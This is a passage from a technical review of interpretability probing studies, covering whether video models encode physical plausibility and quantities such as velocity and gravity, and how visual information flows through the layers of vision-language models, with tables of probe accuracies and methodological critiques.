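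Punzo and colleagues used two benchmarks. Minimal Video Pairs contains pairs of similar-looking clips for which the same question has opposite answers. They kept the questions they could turn into a judgement of whether the event is plausible. A pair counts as correct only if the probe is right about both clips, so independent guessing would score 25%. IntPhys 2 is a harder successor to IntPhys, with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which would happen by chance in one scene out of six (17%).

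The table gives percentages from the best layer for each probe.

| Model | Pairs: linear | Pairs: small network | Pairs: attentive | IntPhys 2: linear | IntPhys 2: attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 | 36.6 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
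| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |

On the pairs, the three V-JEPA models score 43 to 48% with a linear probe and 92 to 95% with an attentive one. For the original V-JEPA, the small network reaches 87.7% using the same token average as the linear probe, so most of the gain does not depend on keeping the tokens separate. The average contains the information, but a weighted sum cannot extract it. Keeping the tokens separate helps VideoMAE much more, raising its score from 64.7 to 91.9%.

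LTX-Video scores highest on the pairs with a linear probe and lowest with an attentive one, so whether generators appear to represent physics better or worse than encoders can depend on the probe. The IntPhys 2 ranking is also uncertain because some scores varied widely between training runs. V-JEPA 2's score of 66.0%, for instance, has a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs.

### Running a video generator backwards

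Before probing a video generator with a labelled clip, a researcher must add noise to the clip. The simplest way is to mix in random noise, as in training. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati and colleagues instead ran the generator's sampler backwards from the clip.

Their method suits samplers that add no fresh noise along the way. In the models they studied, the network estimates a velocity v, which describes how the latent Z should change at time t to become a clean video. Starting from pure noise at t = 0, the sampler takes small steps of size h until t = 1:

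Z(t + h) = Z(t) + h · v(Z(t), t).

Each starting noise leads to exactly one video, so in principle the path can be retraced. The exact backward step requires the velocity at the earlier point, which is not yet known. Esmati and colleagues use the velocity at the current point instead:

Z(t) ≈ Z(t + h) − h · v(Z(t + h), t + h).

Suppose Z is a single number, v equals Z and h is 0.1. The forward step takes 1.00 to 1.10. The approximate backward step takes 1.10 to 1.10 − 0.11 = 0.99, an error of 0.01. Halving h cuts the error per step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total error falls by about half. Esmati and colleagues used 100 steps, and when they generated forwards again from the recovered noise, they reproduced the original clips with minor flaws.

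They then averaged the activations over tokens and trained linear probes on them to tell possible clips from impossible ones. The clips came from IntPhys and InfLevel, a second benchmark that includes violations of gravity and solidity. Halfway along the path, the probes averaged 81.27% on the generator Wan-1.3B, compared with 71.36% on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, the large version of that encoder. All three generators they tested scored higher than all four encoders.

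These figures are averages over all layers, which puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage if the first third of its layers performs close to chance, as Joseph and colleagues found. The generators were also weakest in their first two layers. Out of about 30 layers in each, the best was layer 22 for Wan-1.3B, 21 for CogVideoX-2B and 17 for LTX-2B. Wan-1.3B reached 88.9% at its best. On the harder IntPhys 2, the generators had no general advantage, and every model scored between about 55% and 68%.

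The activations contain information about position and velocity as well as plausibility. In simulated clips of a thrown ball, linear readouts predicted the starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three generators. They predicted the starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 in Wan-1.3B and at least 0.99 in the other two.

When Esmati and colleagues recovered the noise behind each video in 20 backward steps instead of 100, accuracy on Wan-1.3B fell from 82% to 57%, although the recovered noise still reproduced the videos fairly well. A more accurate solver, also with 20 steps, reversed part of the drop. They argue from this that the physical signal belongs to the exact path the generator would follow. Their result shows that a coarse inversion can lower a probe's accuracy, but other researchers have read physical quantities from latents with random noise, which do not lie on that path.

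### What happens when noise disrupts a layer?

Esmati and colleagues also tested which layers affect the plausibility of generated videos. At every step of generation, they added random noise to one layer's output, scaled to the spread of that layer's activations. They then ran the intact model backwards on the finished video and measured how much higher the probe's implausibility score was than for an undisrupted video generated from the same starting noise.

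Disrupting the first nine layers of Wan-1.3B had the greatest effect, although plausibility was easiest to read at layer 22. In CogVideoX-2B, the first few layers mattered most, and in LTX-2B both early and late layers did. One explanation is that early layers establish the motion and later layers turn it into a form that a linear probe can read.

A simpler explanation, however, is that noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones and may damage the whole picture. The probe was trained on undamaged clips, so it might rate a blurred or distorted video as implausible even if every object in it moves correctly. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may inherit the probe's biases. Measuring the objects' movement directly, or comparing the videos with equally damaged ones whose motion is intact, would help separate the two explanations.

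### Speed, momentum and gravity in video generators

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* tests for specific physical quantities in the activations. Kneifl and colleagues used a physics simulator to render 200 clips each of rolling balls, colliding balls and thrown balls. They mixed random noise into the clips' latents, fed them to three large video generators, Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, and recorded the activations. The models also received the first frame of each clip, but no text.

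At a signal-to-noise ratio of −40 dB, where the noise has 10,000 times as much power as the signal, linear probes on the noisy latent performed at chance for every quantity, but probes on the model's layers could already decode the speed and direction of a rolling ball.

The noisy latent must still contain this information, since the layers' only other source is the first frame. A signal 10,000 times weaker than the noise can't be detected in any single number, but averaging 10,000 numbers that carry the same signal would make signal and noise equally strong. Video latents contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, and a trained transformer can combine them far more selectively than a fixed average can.

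In Wan and CogVideoX, the quantities are easiest to read while the latent is still very noisy, but in Open-Sora they become readable only around the middle of denoising. In all three models, they can be read from the first few layers through the last, and most easily in the early to middle layers. The plausibility signal that Esmati and colleagues found was instead weak in the first layers and strongest later in the network. This difference may arise because the studies used different model versions and ways of adding noise, but judging whether an event is possible may also require more processing than reading a ball's speed.

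As the noise decreases, the speed and direction of a rolling ball gradually become decodable from the latent itself, so the layers' advantage over it shrinks. But for gravity and the launch angle of a thrown ball, the layers keep an advantage of 0.40 to 0.69 in R² even at the lowest noise level.

The information is concentrated around the object. Averaging only the tokens in a small disk centred on the ball, 1 to 2% of the total, gave better results than averaging all tokens. A disk of the same size elsewhere was less informative, even when it moved in parallel with the ball. Joseph and colleagues, by contrast, could read direction from across the picture in the encoders they studied.

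Tokens from a single moment also contain information about the rest of the clip. In the collision clips, Kneifl and colleagues predicted a ball's speed after the collision using only tokens from before it. Depending on the model, this gave 51 to 80% of the R² obtained from tokens after the collision. The information may come from later frames rather than a forecast, because those frames are also in the input and attention connects all parts of the clip.

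Linear probes could also read total momentum, but it is less clear which quantity they detected. In these clips, the magnitude of the momentum correlates with kinetic energy (0.85) and total mass (0.71). A ball's mass depends on its size, which is visible in a single frame.

To check whether the probes had learned only one kind of scene, Kneifl and colleagues changed the background, the camera angle, or the number or shape of the objects. They kept each probe's direction and refitted only its scale and offset, using ten clips of the new scene. The median R² fell slightly for Wan (0.981 to 0.876) and CogVideoX (0.977 to 0.905), and much more for Open-Sora (0.842 to 0.295).

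These results show that the activations encode the state of a moving object in some detail. Kneifl and colleagues note that they did not test whether the models represent the laws connecting those states. Such a test might check whether the encoded height and velocity at one moment determine the next encoded height according to the law of gravity, including for values of gravity that the probe was not trained on.

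### Is the signal already in the input?

Esmati and colleagues argue that the generator constructs the plausibility signal. Their main evidence is that a linear probe on the clean latent, before the transformer processes it, performed at chance. Ghorbani re-examined this using Wan 2.1's latent. He encoded the first 97 frames of each IntPhys development clip, which gives 25 latent frames, each a 32 by 32 grid with 16 numbers per position. The published code did not include the latent probe, so he rebuilt it from the paper's description.

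The readouts in the table are all linear, except that some first take the absolute value of the change from one latent frame to the next. Each pair contains a possible and an impossible clip from the same scenario, and the pairwise score is the share of pairs in which the possible clip scores higher. Chance is 50% for both scores.

| What the readout receives | Per clip (%) | Pairwise (%) |
|---|---|---|
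| Average over time and space | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| Each frame, averaged over space | 51.5 | 50.4 |
| Each frame, on a 4 × 4 grid | 50.9 | 54.4 |
| The same, with signed changes | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| Each frame's spatial average, with the size of its changes | 53.4 | 57.4 |
| Size of the changes on the 4 × 4 grid | 61.8 | 77.9 |
| The 4 × 4 grid, with the size of its changes | 62.1 | 79.6 |

The first row confirms the original result, but the information is present in the latent. Averaging over time hides it because the average does not depend on the order of the frames. Suppose a number in the latent is 1 when a ball is visible at a certain place and 0 otherwise. A ball that passes behind a post gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and a ball that blinks out of existence twice gives 1, 0, 1, 0. Both average 0.5, so no readout of the average, however complex, can tell them apart.

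Keeping the frames separate is not enough if the readout is linear. A simplified scenario with two possible and two impossible clips shows why.

| Clip | Values over time | Average | Size of the middle change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball stays (possible) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No ball (possible) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball vanishes (impossible) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ball appears (impossible) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

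Adding the two possible clips frame by frame gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and so does adding the two impossible ones. Any weighted sum of the frames therefore has the same average for both pairs, so it cannot separate possible clips from impossible ones. This is the exclusive-or problem again, because a clip is impossible when exactly one of "visible before" and "visible after" is true. Signed changes do not help, because the −1 of the vanishing ball and the +1 of the appearing ball cancel out. Their absolute values are both 1, which a linear readout can use directly.

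The order of operations also matters. When Ghorbani averaged each frame over space before measuring the size of the change, the readout reached only 57.4%. A transformer can detect local changes before a researcher averages its tokens, so a linear probe on averaged activations can succeed where the same probe on the averaged latent fails.

Ghorbani's result is unlikely to be due to chance or to the way the impossible clips were made. The best readout scored at least 79% for all three kinds of violation, and none of 1,000 repetitions with shuffled labels did as well. If IntPhys's designers had left a visible jump where they joined two recordings, the impossible clip in each pair should contain the largest sudden change. But choosing the clip with the largest change was right exactly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The readout must therefore use where and when the changes occur as well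 as their size. Ghorbani also cites Internò and colleagues (2026), who detected violations from frame-to-frame changes in the features of image encoders.

### Why pairwise and per-clip scores differ

The best readout that uses only the size of the changes classifies 77.9% of pairs correctly but only 61.8% of individual clips. Comparing two clips cancels out whatever they share, while judging clips individually requires using the same threshold for every scene.

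For example, a busy scene might have change scores of 8 for the possible clip and 9 for the impossible one, while a quiet scene has 2 and 3. The impossible clip scores higher in both pairs, so the pairwise accuracy is 100%. But a single threshold can classify at most three of the four clips correctly, because the possible clip in the busy scene scores higher than the impossible clip in the quiet one.

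Differences between scenes appear to have a large effect. If scores were normally distributed and scenes did not differ, a pairwise accuracy of 77.9% would correspond to about 71% per clip, not the observed 61.8%.

Ghorbani's 77.9% is therefore not comparable with the 81.27% for Wan-1.3B, which is a per-clip score. The closest equivalent in his results is 62.1%, but this comparison is still imperfect because the Wan-1.3B score also includes InfLevel and is an average over layers.

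### What the reanalysis leaves open

Ghorbani's result removes the main evidence that the generator's input lacks information about plausibility. It is consistent with the finding that linear probes cannot decode plausibility from that input, and with the transformer adding something useful. Per-clip scores are about 62% for the latent and 81% for the layers, so the transformer may well make plausibility much easier to decode. The claim that the transformer "constructs" the signal may be right if "constructing" means making it usable, but no layer can contain more information about plausibility than the latent and the text prompt together.

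The reanalysis covers only Wan's latent and one benchmark. Conditional probing with the change features as the baseline would show how much information a layer adds to those features. A tuned nonlinear readout of the latent would also make a stronger baseline. Ghorbani's small neural network, trained on the latent, got only 53.9% of pairs right, probably because about 290 training clips were too few.

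Kneifl and colleagues report that a linear probe recovers little about gravity even from the clean latent, but they gave the probe only an average over time. That average covers only the tokens in a disk that moves with the ball, so the probe never receives the ball's path directly. Gravity can be calculated from that path, just as a jumping figure's fall rate can be calculated from the path of its centre of mass. The latent contains enough detail to rebuild the video, so a program could track the ball in the decoded frames and calculate its acceleration. The low baseline score therefore shows only that a linear probe recovers little about gravity from this kind of average.

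Kneifl and colleagues have stronger evidence that the transformer combines information over time. They also probed single latent frames, each of which covers only four or eight video frames. Probing the clean latent for gravity gave an R² of 0.07 to 0.12, while probing the transformer's activations at the same position gave 0.41 to 0.81. Attention had evidently brought information from the rest of the input clip to that position.

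### Discarding implausible videos early

A plausibility probe can be useful even if it only detects information that was already in the input. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the intermediate layers of CogVideoX-2B, using clips with random noise added. During generation, the probes rank several unfinished videos so the software can drop the least plausible and use the remaining computation on the others. They compared this method with choosing at random and with generating all the candidates before selecting one, among other methods.

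According to Ghorbani, neither their study nor the other video studies compared probes with an equally well-tuned readout of the generator's estimate of the clean video. In motion models, that comparison removed most of the apparent hidden knowledge. In video models, such a readout might identify failing videos as early as the probes do.

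## Where is visual information held inside a vision-language model?

Suppose a user shows a vision-language model a street scene and asks, "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" The language model receives the picture as visual tokens, followed by the question, and predicts the first word of its answer from the last layer's activation at the final input token. Information about the pedestrian therefore has to travel from a few of the encoder's patches to that one vector. A probe can test for this information at any point along the way, and the meaning of its score depends on which point is tested.

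### Choosing which tokens to probe

Each token in a language model can draw only on the tokens before it. If the picture comes before the question, the visual tokens can't contain any information about the question, as Liu, Kamath and colleagues point out in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025). A probe on these tokens therefore tests what the model represents about the picture regardless of the question. Text placed before the picture does change the visual tokens. When the prompt began by saying that the picture showed a highway at night, the score for segmenting night-time road scenes from these tokens rose from 63.4 to 68.2. An irrelevant sentence about croissants and tea did not help (63.2).

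The question's tokens collect information from the picture through attention, but the answer depends on these tokens more in some tasks than in others. *What's in the Image?* (2024) tested this dependence by blocking attention between groups of tokens. When the generated words could not attend to the visual tokens, the model still described some of the picture (an F1 score of 0.4, where 1 is perfect), using what the question's tokens had collected. The description failed completely when the question's tokens could not attend to the visual tokens.

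For counting dots, however, *Counting Circuits* (2026) found that the question's tokens hardly matter. It copied activations from the model's run on one picture into its run on another. Before layer 15, copying the visual tokens' activations strongly affected the count in the answer. From layer 15 on, their effect dropped sharply and the last token's effect rose, peaking at layer 23.

The last token is the natural place to test whether information has reached a position where it can affect the next word. An average over all tokens is the least specific choice. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens, so with 24 text tokens the last token contributes only 1/600 of the average, and information encoded only there may be hard to detect. The average also includes the question tokens, which causes a separate problem.

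### When the question gives away the answer

Imagine a test with 200 pictures and two questions:

| Question | Answer is yes | Answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a car?" | 80 | 20 |
| "Is there a horse?" | 20 | 80 |

If half of all answers are yes, guessing scores 50%. A probe on the text tokens could score 80% without any information about the pictures, by predicting yes when the question mentions a car and no when it mentions a horse. A control probe trained on shuffled labels would score about 50%, so the 30-point gap could be mistaken for visual information. A probe trained on the question alone would also reach 80%, which would reveal the mistake. Researchers can prevent the problem by asking the same question about every picture, or by balancing the answers to each question.

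Text-only baselines can be strong. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether CLIP's text encoder represents the spatial relation in a caption. A linear probe given only a list of the caption's words scored 0.359 on the paper's measure, while a linear probe on the encoder's last-layer summary vector scored 0.066. No layer's summary vector matched the word list, even with a nonlinear probe.

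In the VLM-Lens experiments, Sheta and colleagues used questions about CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes containing simple coloured solids. They grouped the questions by type of answer: colour, material, number, shape, size, or yes/no. A typical question asks for the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as a big brown object. They tested whether a probe could predict the answer from the average of all input tokens at the middle or last layer of each of eight models.

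The probes were almost perfect for many question types on Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o, especially at the last layer, but on LLaVA-1.5-7B they were only slightly better than control probes trained on shuffled labels. Across the eight models, colour was the easiest property to read. Material, number and shape were harder, but the probes also did well on them in models trained to follow instructions, such as Qwen2-VL, MiniCPM-o and InternVL.

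Sheta and colleagues report no question-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of each score comes from the picture. A question that asks how many green metallic cylinders are to the right of a tiny one probably has a small number as its answer, and a probe could learn that from the wording. Their control does not address this because it shuffles labels from example to example. Unlike the fixed random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task, shuffled labels cannot be predicted on new examples, so the control only measures the accuracy of guessing. Raw accuracies for different properties are also hard to compare, since CLEVR has eight colours but only two sizes.

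In another VLM-Lens experiment, Sheta and colleagues kept the prompt fixed. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B pictures of colour words in conflicting colours, such as "white" written in yellow on blue, and asked for the colour in one word. They then measured how similar the model's activations were to its activations for photographs of each colour. The activations reflected all three colours. The background colour was the strongest, perhaps because it fills most of the picture, followed by the colour the word names and then the colour of its letters.

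### From the vision encoder to the last token

In their driving study, Theodoridis and colleagues asked the same question about every picture in a set, so the wording could not reveal the answer. They tested five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. They trained each probe on 400 simulated pictures per answer and tested it on 50 from a different simulated town. They repeated this with the object at distances of 5 to 50 metres.

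Theodoridis and colleagues averaged over all patches for the encoder and projector. For the language model, they joined the average of the visual tokens to the last token. Averaging discards the layout of the picture, so for properties that depend on left and right, they averaged the left and right parts separately and joined the results, a method they call region pooling.

The table shows probe accuracy in per cent for the closest objects, at 5 metres (10 for the side of the road). The number before the slash is for the average over patches at the encoder's last layer, and the one after it is for the last token at the language model's last layer.

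| Property | Guessing | Ovis2.5 | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50 | 94.9 / 99.5 | 98.1 / 94.8 | 99.8 / 95.7 |
| Traffic barrel present | 50 | 99.1 / 100 | 93.8 / 99.6 | 96.3 / 100 |
| Number of pedestrians (0–4) | 20 | 72.8 / 88.9 | 61.3 / 84.6 | 74.4 / 88.2 |
| Number of barrels (0–4) | 20 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 73.8 / 96.1 | 87.0 / 97.6 |
| Which truck indicator is lit | 50 | 57.7 / 100 | 53.9 / 99.9 | 52.8 / 99.9 |
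| Pedestrian's side of the road | 50 | 62.6 / 99.8 | 72.6 / 97.9 | 73.6 / 100 |
| Pedestrian's walking direction | 50 | 66.4 / 64.9 | 56.2 / 63.0 | 58.0 / 60.5 |
| Bicycle's direction | 50 | 86.2 / 84.0 | 70.1 / 79.0 | 80.1 / 75.0 |

The presence of an object is already easy to read from the middle to late layers of the encoder. Counts are partly readable there and become easier to read over a few middle layers of the language model. In Ovis2.5, with objects at 10 metres, accuracy rises from about 74% at layer 12 to 90% at layer 16.

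The lit indicator shows the sharpest change. Probes on averaged activations perform close to chance throughout the encoder, then rise from about 55% to 95% accuracy within one or two middle layers of the language model. The encoder already holds the information in the arrangement of its patches, since region pooling gives about 92% for Ovis2.5 and 86% for Qwen3-VL at 5 metres. The language model evidently combines the patches into a form that a linear probe can decode.

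At short distances, region pooling can recover some information from the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL about which way a pedestrian or bicycle is moving. This information never becomes easy to read from the last token, so Theodoridis and colleagues regard the language model as the main bottleneck for direction at close range.

The loss of visual information about distant objects begins in the encoder. At 30 metres, a pedestrian measures only 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image, and at 20 metres or more, the lit indicator is barely readable anywhere. The two versions trained for spatial reasoning and the one trained for driving showed much the same patterns as the general models.

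Each test set was small, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval averages about 8 points below the reported accuracy. The pedestrian probes transfer to real photographs, with 82 to 98% accuracy for presence and 62 to 90% for number, although the number test used only 52 photographs. Theodoridis and colleagues had no comparable photographs for the indicators or the side of the road. A high last-token score also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since some of the models answer at chance even when the probe is almost perfect.

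### Does the projector lose information?

In Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, counts become slightly harder to read after the projector and then easier again inside the language model. The projector is the only route from the encoder to the language model in these two models, so the information that reappears must have passed through it in a form that is harder to read from a linear average. The drop for direction in InternVL3.5 is larger and does not reverse, so that projector may destroy some of the information about direction.

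*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) compared each picture's nearest neighbours before and after projection and found that 40 to 60% of them changed. Such changes harm searches for similar pictures, but they don't necessarily make any property harder to probe. Suppose picture A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2), so that A's nearest neighbour is B. If the projector multiplies the first coordinate by ten, B moves to (10, 0) and C becomes A's nearest neighbour, but a linear probe can read both coordinates as well as before.

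In their other test, which comes closer to measuring information loss, Li and colleagues trained a network to rebuild each patch's original vector from the projected one. When a model struggled with a question, the poorly rebuilt patches tended to lie in the parts of the picture that mattered for answering it. However, the rebuilding errors may partly reflect the limits of the trained network.

Training the whole system can also change the encoder. Liu and colleagues compared the visual tokens in LLaVA-OneVision-7B with those from its encoder, SigLIP, before multimodal training. The original SigLIP scored higher than the projector's output on all six tests, which involved outlining objects or finding matching points in different pictures. The best visual representation inside the language model improved on the projector's output in every test, but still scored below the original SigLIP in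 three. The comparison favours the language model because its best representation was the highest-scoring one from all layers and attention heads. It also doesn't show whether the retrained encoder or the projector caused the initial drop.

Some information may be easier to find in earlier layers of the encoder. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) fed the language model features from different layers of a CLIP encoder. Shallow and middle layers worked better for counting and locating objects, while deep layers were essential for reading text. Qwen3-VL sends features from several encoder layers into the early layers of its language model. The main projector's output is therefore only part of what the language model receives, and a property that is hard to decode at the end of the encoder may still reach the language model from an earlier layer.

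### Object classes in the visual tokens

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) examined how a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Next represents the main object in a picture. They averaged the activations of the visual tokens at a given layer and trained a linear probe on the result to choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Probes throughout the language model performed about as well as linear classifiers on specialised image encoders. A linear probe can therefore identify a detailed object category from the average, even though averaging discards the layout of the picture.

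To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took the difference between the average activations of two classes and added it to every visual token. Pushing a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic, so the description kept the outdoor setting. They repeated this for 50 random pairs of classes and had another language model grade the descriptions. Its grades largely agreed with people's judgements. The intervention worked best in early layers and had less effect in deeper ones.

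Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the model no longer needs the visual tokens in later layers, so they set all of them to zero, one layer at a time. This ruined the description in early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. Probes can still identify the object from visual tokens in later layers, even though the model apparently makes little use of them there. However, the test measured only whether the description was coherent. A fluent description of the wrong object would also have passed, so the result is weaker evidence of when the object's identity has moved to the text tokens.

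They also tried to change what the model described by adding directions derived from text to its visual tokens. One set of directions came from the output weights for the class names, and another from the activations that the names produced as text. Neither set worked better than random directions. At the layers where the visual tokens matter most, the model therefore seems to encode an object in a picture differently from the object's name.

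Sparse autoencoders gave a similar result. These networks learn to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large set. Rajaram and colleagues trained them on five layers and asked people to judge whether each feature responded to the same concept in pictures and in text. The share of features that did was larger in deeper layers. About 20 features reproduced most of the effect of a class direction, so the autoencoders had found the object classes without labels.

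### Assigning functions to layers

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) tried to work out what each layer does by changing the question. They paired ImageNet photographs of dogs with the question "Does this image show an animal?" and trained a linear probe on each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify the breed from the last token. The question stayed the same during training, so its wording could not help the probes identify the breed. Breeds are also similar enough that small changes in the activations can cause mistakes.

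Yu and Lee then changed the question and tested the same probes, without retraining them, on new photographs. They kept only photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both questions.

| Change to the question | Expected answer | Accuracy of the breed probes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: "image" becomes "picture", or "show" becomes "feature" | Still yes | Stable in layers 1–4, much lower in the middle layers, then recovers |
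| Meaning: "animal" becomes "plane" | No | Stable in layers 1–4, then falls and stays low in the deep layers |
| Answer format: "yes or no" becomes "1 or 0" | The same, written as a digit | Rises from layer 12 to 15, then falls |

Replacing "show" with "feature" alone cost about 40% of accuracy at layer 13. From these patterns, Yu and Lee divide the model into four stages:

- **Layers 1–4, visual grounding.** The last token receives information from the picture, and the wording of the question hardly affects it.
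- **Layers 5–11, lexical integration.** The model combines the picture with the exact words of the question.
- **Layers 12–15, semantic reasoning.** The model settles on an answer. The probes transfer better between "yes" and "1" here because both express the same decision.
- **Layers 16–32, answer formatting.** The activations depend increasingly on the word or digit that the model is about to produce.

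The version of LLaVA-Next built on the language model LLaMA-3 showed nearly the same stages, although it uses four times as many visual tokens and different training data. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, only the first layer was insensitive to wording. Integration lasted until layer 10, reasoning ran from about layer 10 to 20, and formatting began at layer 21. Reasoning thus ended about 70% of the way through Qwen2-VL, but less than halfway through LLaVA-1.5.

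Yu and Lee attribute this difference to the design of the underlying language model. That is plausible, but Qwen2-VL also differs from LLaVA in its image processing and training data, and it is the only model of its family in the comparison.

The probes also don't directly measure what the stage names describe. They identify the breed, which none of the questions ask about, and a drop in their accuracy does not mean that the breed has become unreadable. Suppose two breeds have the values −1 and +1 along the probe's direction, and the probe separates them at 0. If the new wording adds 2 to both values, they become 1 and 3, and the probe assigns both to the same breed. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but a retrained probe would separate them perfectly at 2.

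The experiment therefore shows which layers' activations change when the question changes. It supports the broad pattern that wording matters in earlier layers and the form of the answer in later ones. The claim that the model reasons in layers 12 to 15 is more of an interpretation. Retraining the probes on each new question would show whether the information about the breed is lost or only shifted, and copying activations between runs would test whether layers 12 to 15 determine the answer.

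### Why layer numbers differ between studies

Even a single model seems to use different kinds of visual information at different depths. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) swapped visual tokens between paired pictures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and recorded how often the answer changed. Swapping affected counting most around layer 12, locating objects at layer 18 and reading text at layer 22. Recognising objects depended most on early layers, but almost all layers had some influence on it.

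This result may be compatible with the finding in *Line of Sight* that the visual tokens hardly matter after layer 12. A general description can remain coherent without those tokens, while reading a sign may require a detail that the model has not yet copied to the text tokens. The two experiments also used different models. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reports that other researchers located text reading in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL but in the early layers of Phi-4 and InternVL.

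Properties also differ in how many layers they remain readable for in the visual tokens. Object classes can be read throughout LLaVA-Next. Liu and colleagues report that in LLaVA-OneVision, the information needed to outline objects builds up until layers 14 and 15 and then drops steeply. They mostly used fixed comparisons such as nearest neighbours instead of trained probes, so the later layers may still contain this information in another form. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that count probes on visual tokens became less accurate after the middle layers in Qwen3-VL but not in InternVL2.

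Probe accuracy can depend as much on the difficulty of the images as on the model. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes read counts with 100% accuracy at every layer, but the model had only two encoder layers and two language-model layers and processed synthetic images. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a larger model represents pedestrians who partly hide one another.

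For spatial relations, *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reports that probes on the last token were more than 92% accurate from the first layer onwards in seven models. In the driving study, the lit indicator became readable only in the middle layers, probably partly because an indicator is a small detail. The questions in the spatial study also listed possible relations, which may have narrowed the choice. Its control with shuffled labels would not reveal this.

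Some probes also rely on information that the model lacks. *CueClash* (2026) shows that a linear probe can read an object's depth from the language-model layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, but it uses the object's exact outline to select the visual tokens for the probe, while the model has to locate the object without it. A probe applied to the average of all the visual tokens could fail on the same activations, because most of those tokens represent other parts of the picture.

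## Why does a vision-language model answer wrongly when a probe can read the right answer?

In the driving study, some of the small models answered at chance about properties that a linear probe could read almost perfectly from the last token. This gap has four possible explanations, and several may apply to the same model, so it does not necessarily mean that the model contains the right answer but fails to give it.

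| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present but unused | The last token encodes the pedestrian, but this hardly affects the answer | Probes succeed up to the last layers, and strengthening the information corrects the answer |
| It is lost before the answer | The visual tokens encode the pedestrian, but the last token does not | Probes fail from some point onwards, even larger ones and ones that see the tokens separately |
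| A learned expectation overrides it | Pictures of crossings in the training data usually showed pedestrians, so the model says yes to any crossing | The score for "yes" falls when the pedestrian disappears, but not enough to change the answer |
| The probe learned the task from its labels | The probe saw hundreds of examples of what counts as "ahead", while the model saw only the question | The gap closes when researchers tune the model's output on the same examples |

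### Following the information through the model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with direct readouts of their vision encoders on tasks that depend on visual detail, such as judging depth or finding the same point in two pictures. The VLMs did much worse than their encoders, falling almost to chance.

Fu and colleagues probed the visual representations at every layer to find out whether information degrades as it passes through the model. The probes did about as well as the encoder, so loss of information from the visual tokens is not the main cause of the wrong answers. The models' multiple-choice answers also resembled those of baselines that never saw the picture. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

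For some of these tasks, a readout doesn't need labels. To match points between pictures, for example, it can compare the encoder's features at the reference point with those at each option and choose the most similar option. If such a readout beats the VLM, its advantage can't come from having learned the task from examples.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, found that VLMs fail at different stages in different tasks. They trained linear probes on the average output of the encoder, the projector and the language model, and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the model's text answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two VLMs.

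| Model and task | Encoder | Projector | Language model's output | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B, everyday objects | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B, counting to four | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B, dog breeds | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, everyday objects | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |

InstructBLIP's output clearly contains information that is missing from its text. For dog breeds, however, accuracy drops earlier, between the encoder and the language model's output. The probe on that output did little better than the text, even though it had the same labels as the encoder's probe, so labels alone can't explain why the encoder's probe does so well. Either the language model loses the breed information or averaging its output tokens hides it. Averaging may well be the cause, since Yu and Lee's probes could distinguish breeds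 using the last token of the related model LLaVA-1.5.

Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the model never learned to connect each breed's visual features with its name. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples (0.17%) concern dog breeds.

On questions about above, below, left and right, the text answers were more accurate than the probes on the encoder and projector. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to weak encoders, but their probes received an average over all patches, which discards much of the layout. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) uses a probe better suited to such questions, a small convolutional network that preserves the positions of the encoder's patches and predicts the layout of a grid.

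### Documents and the choice of token

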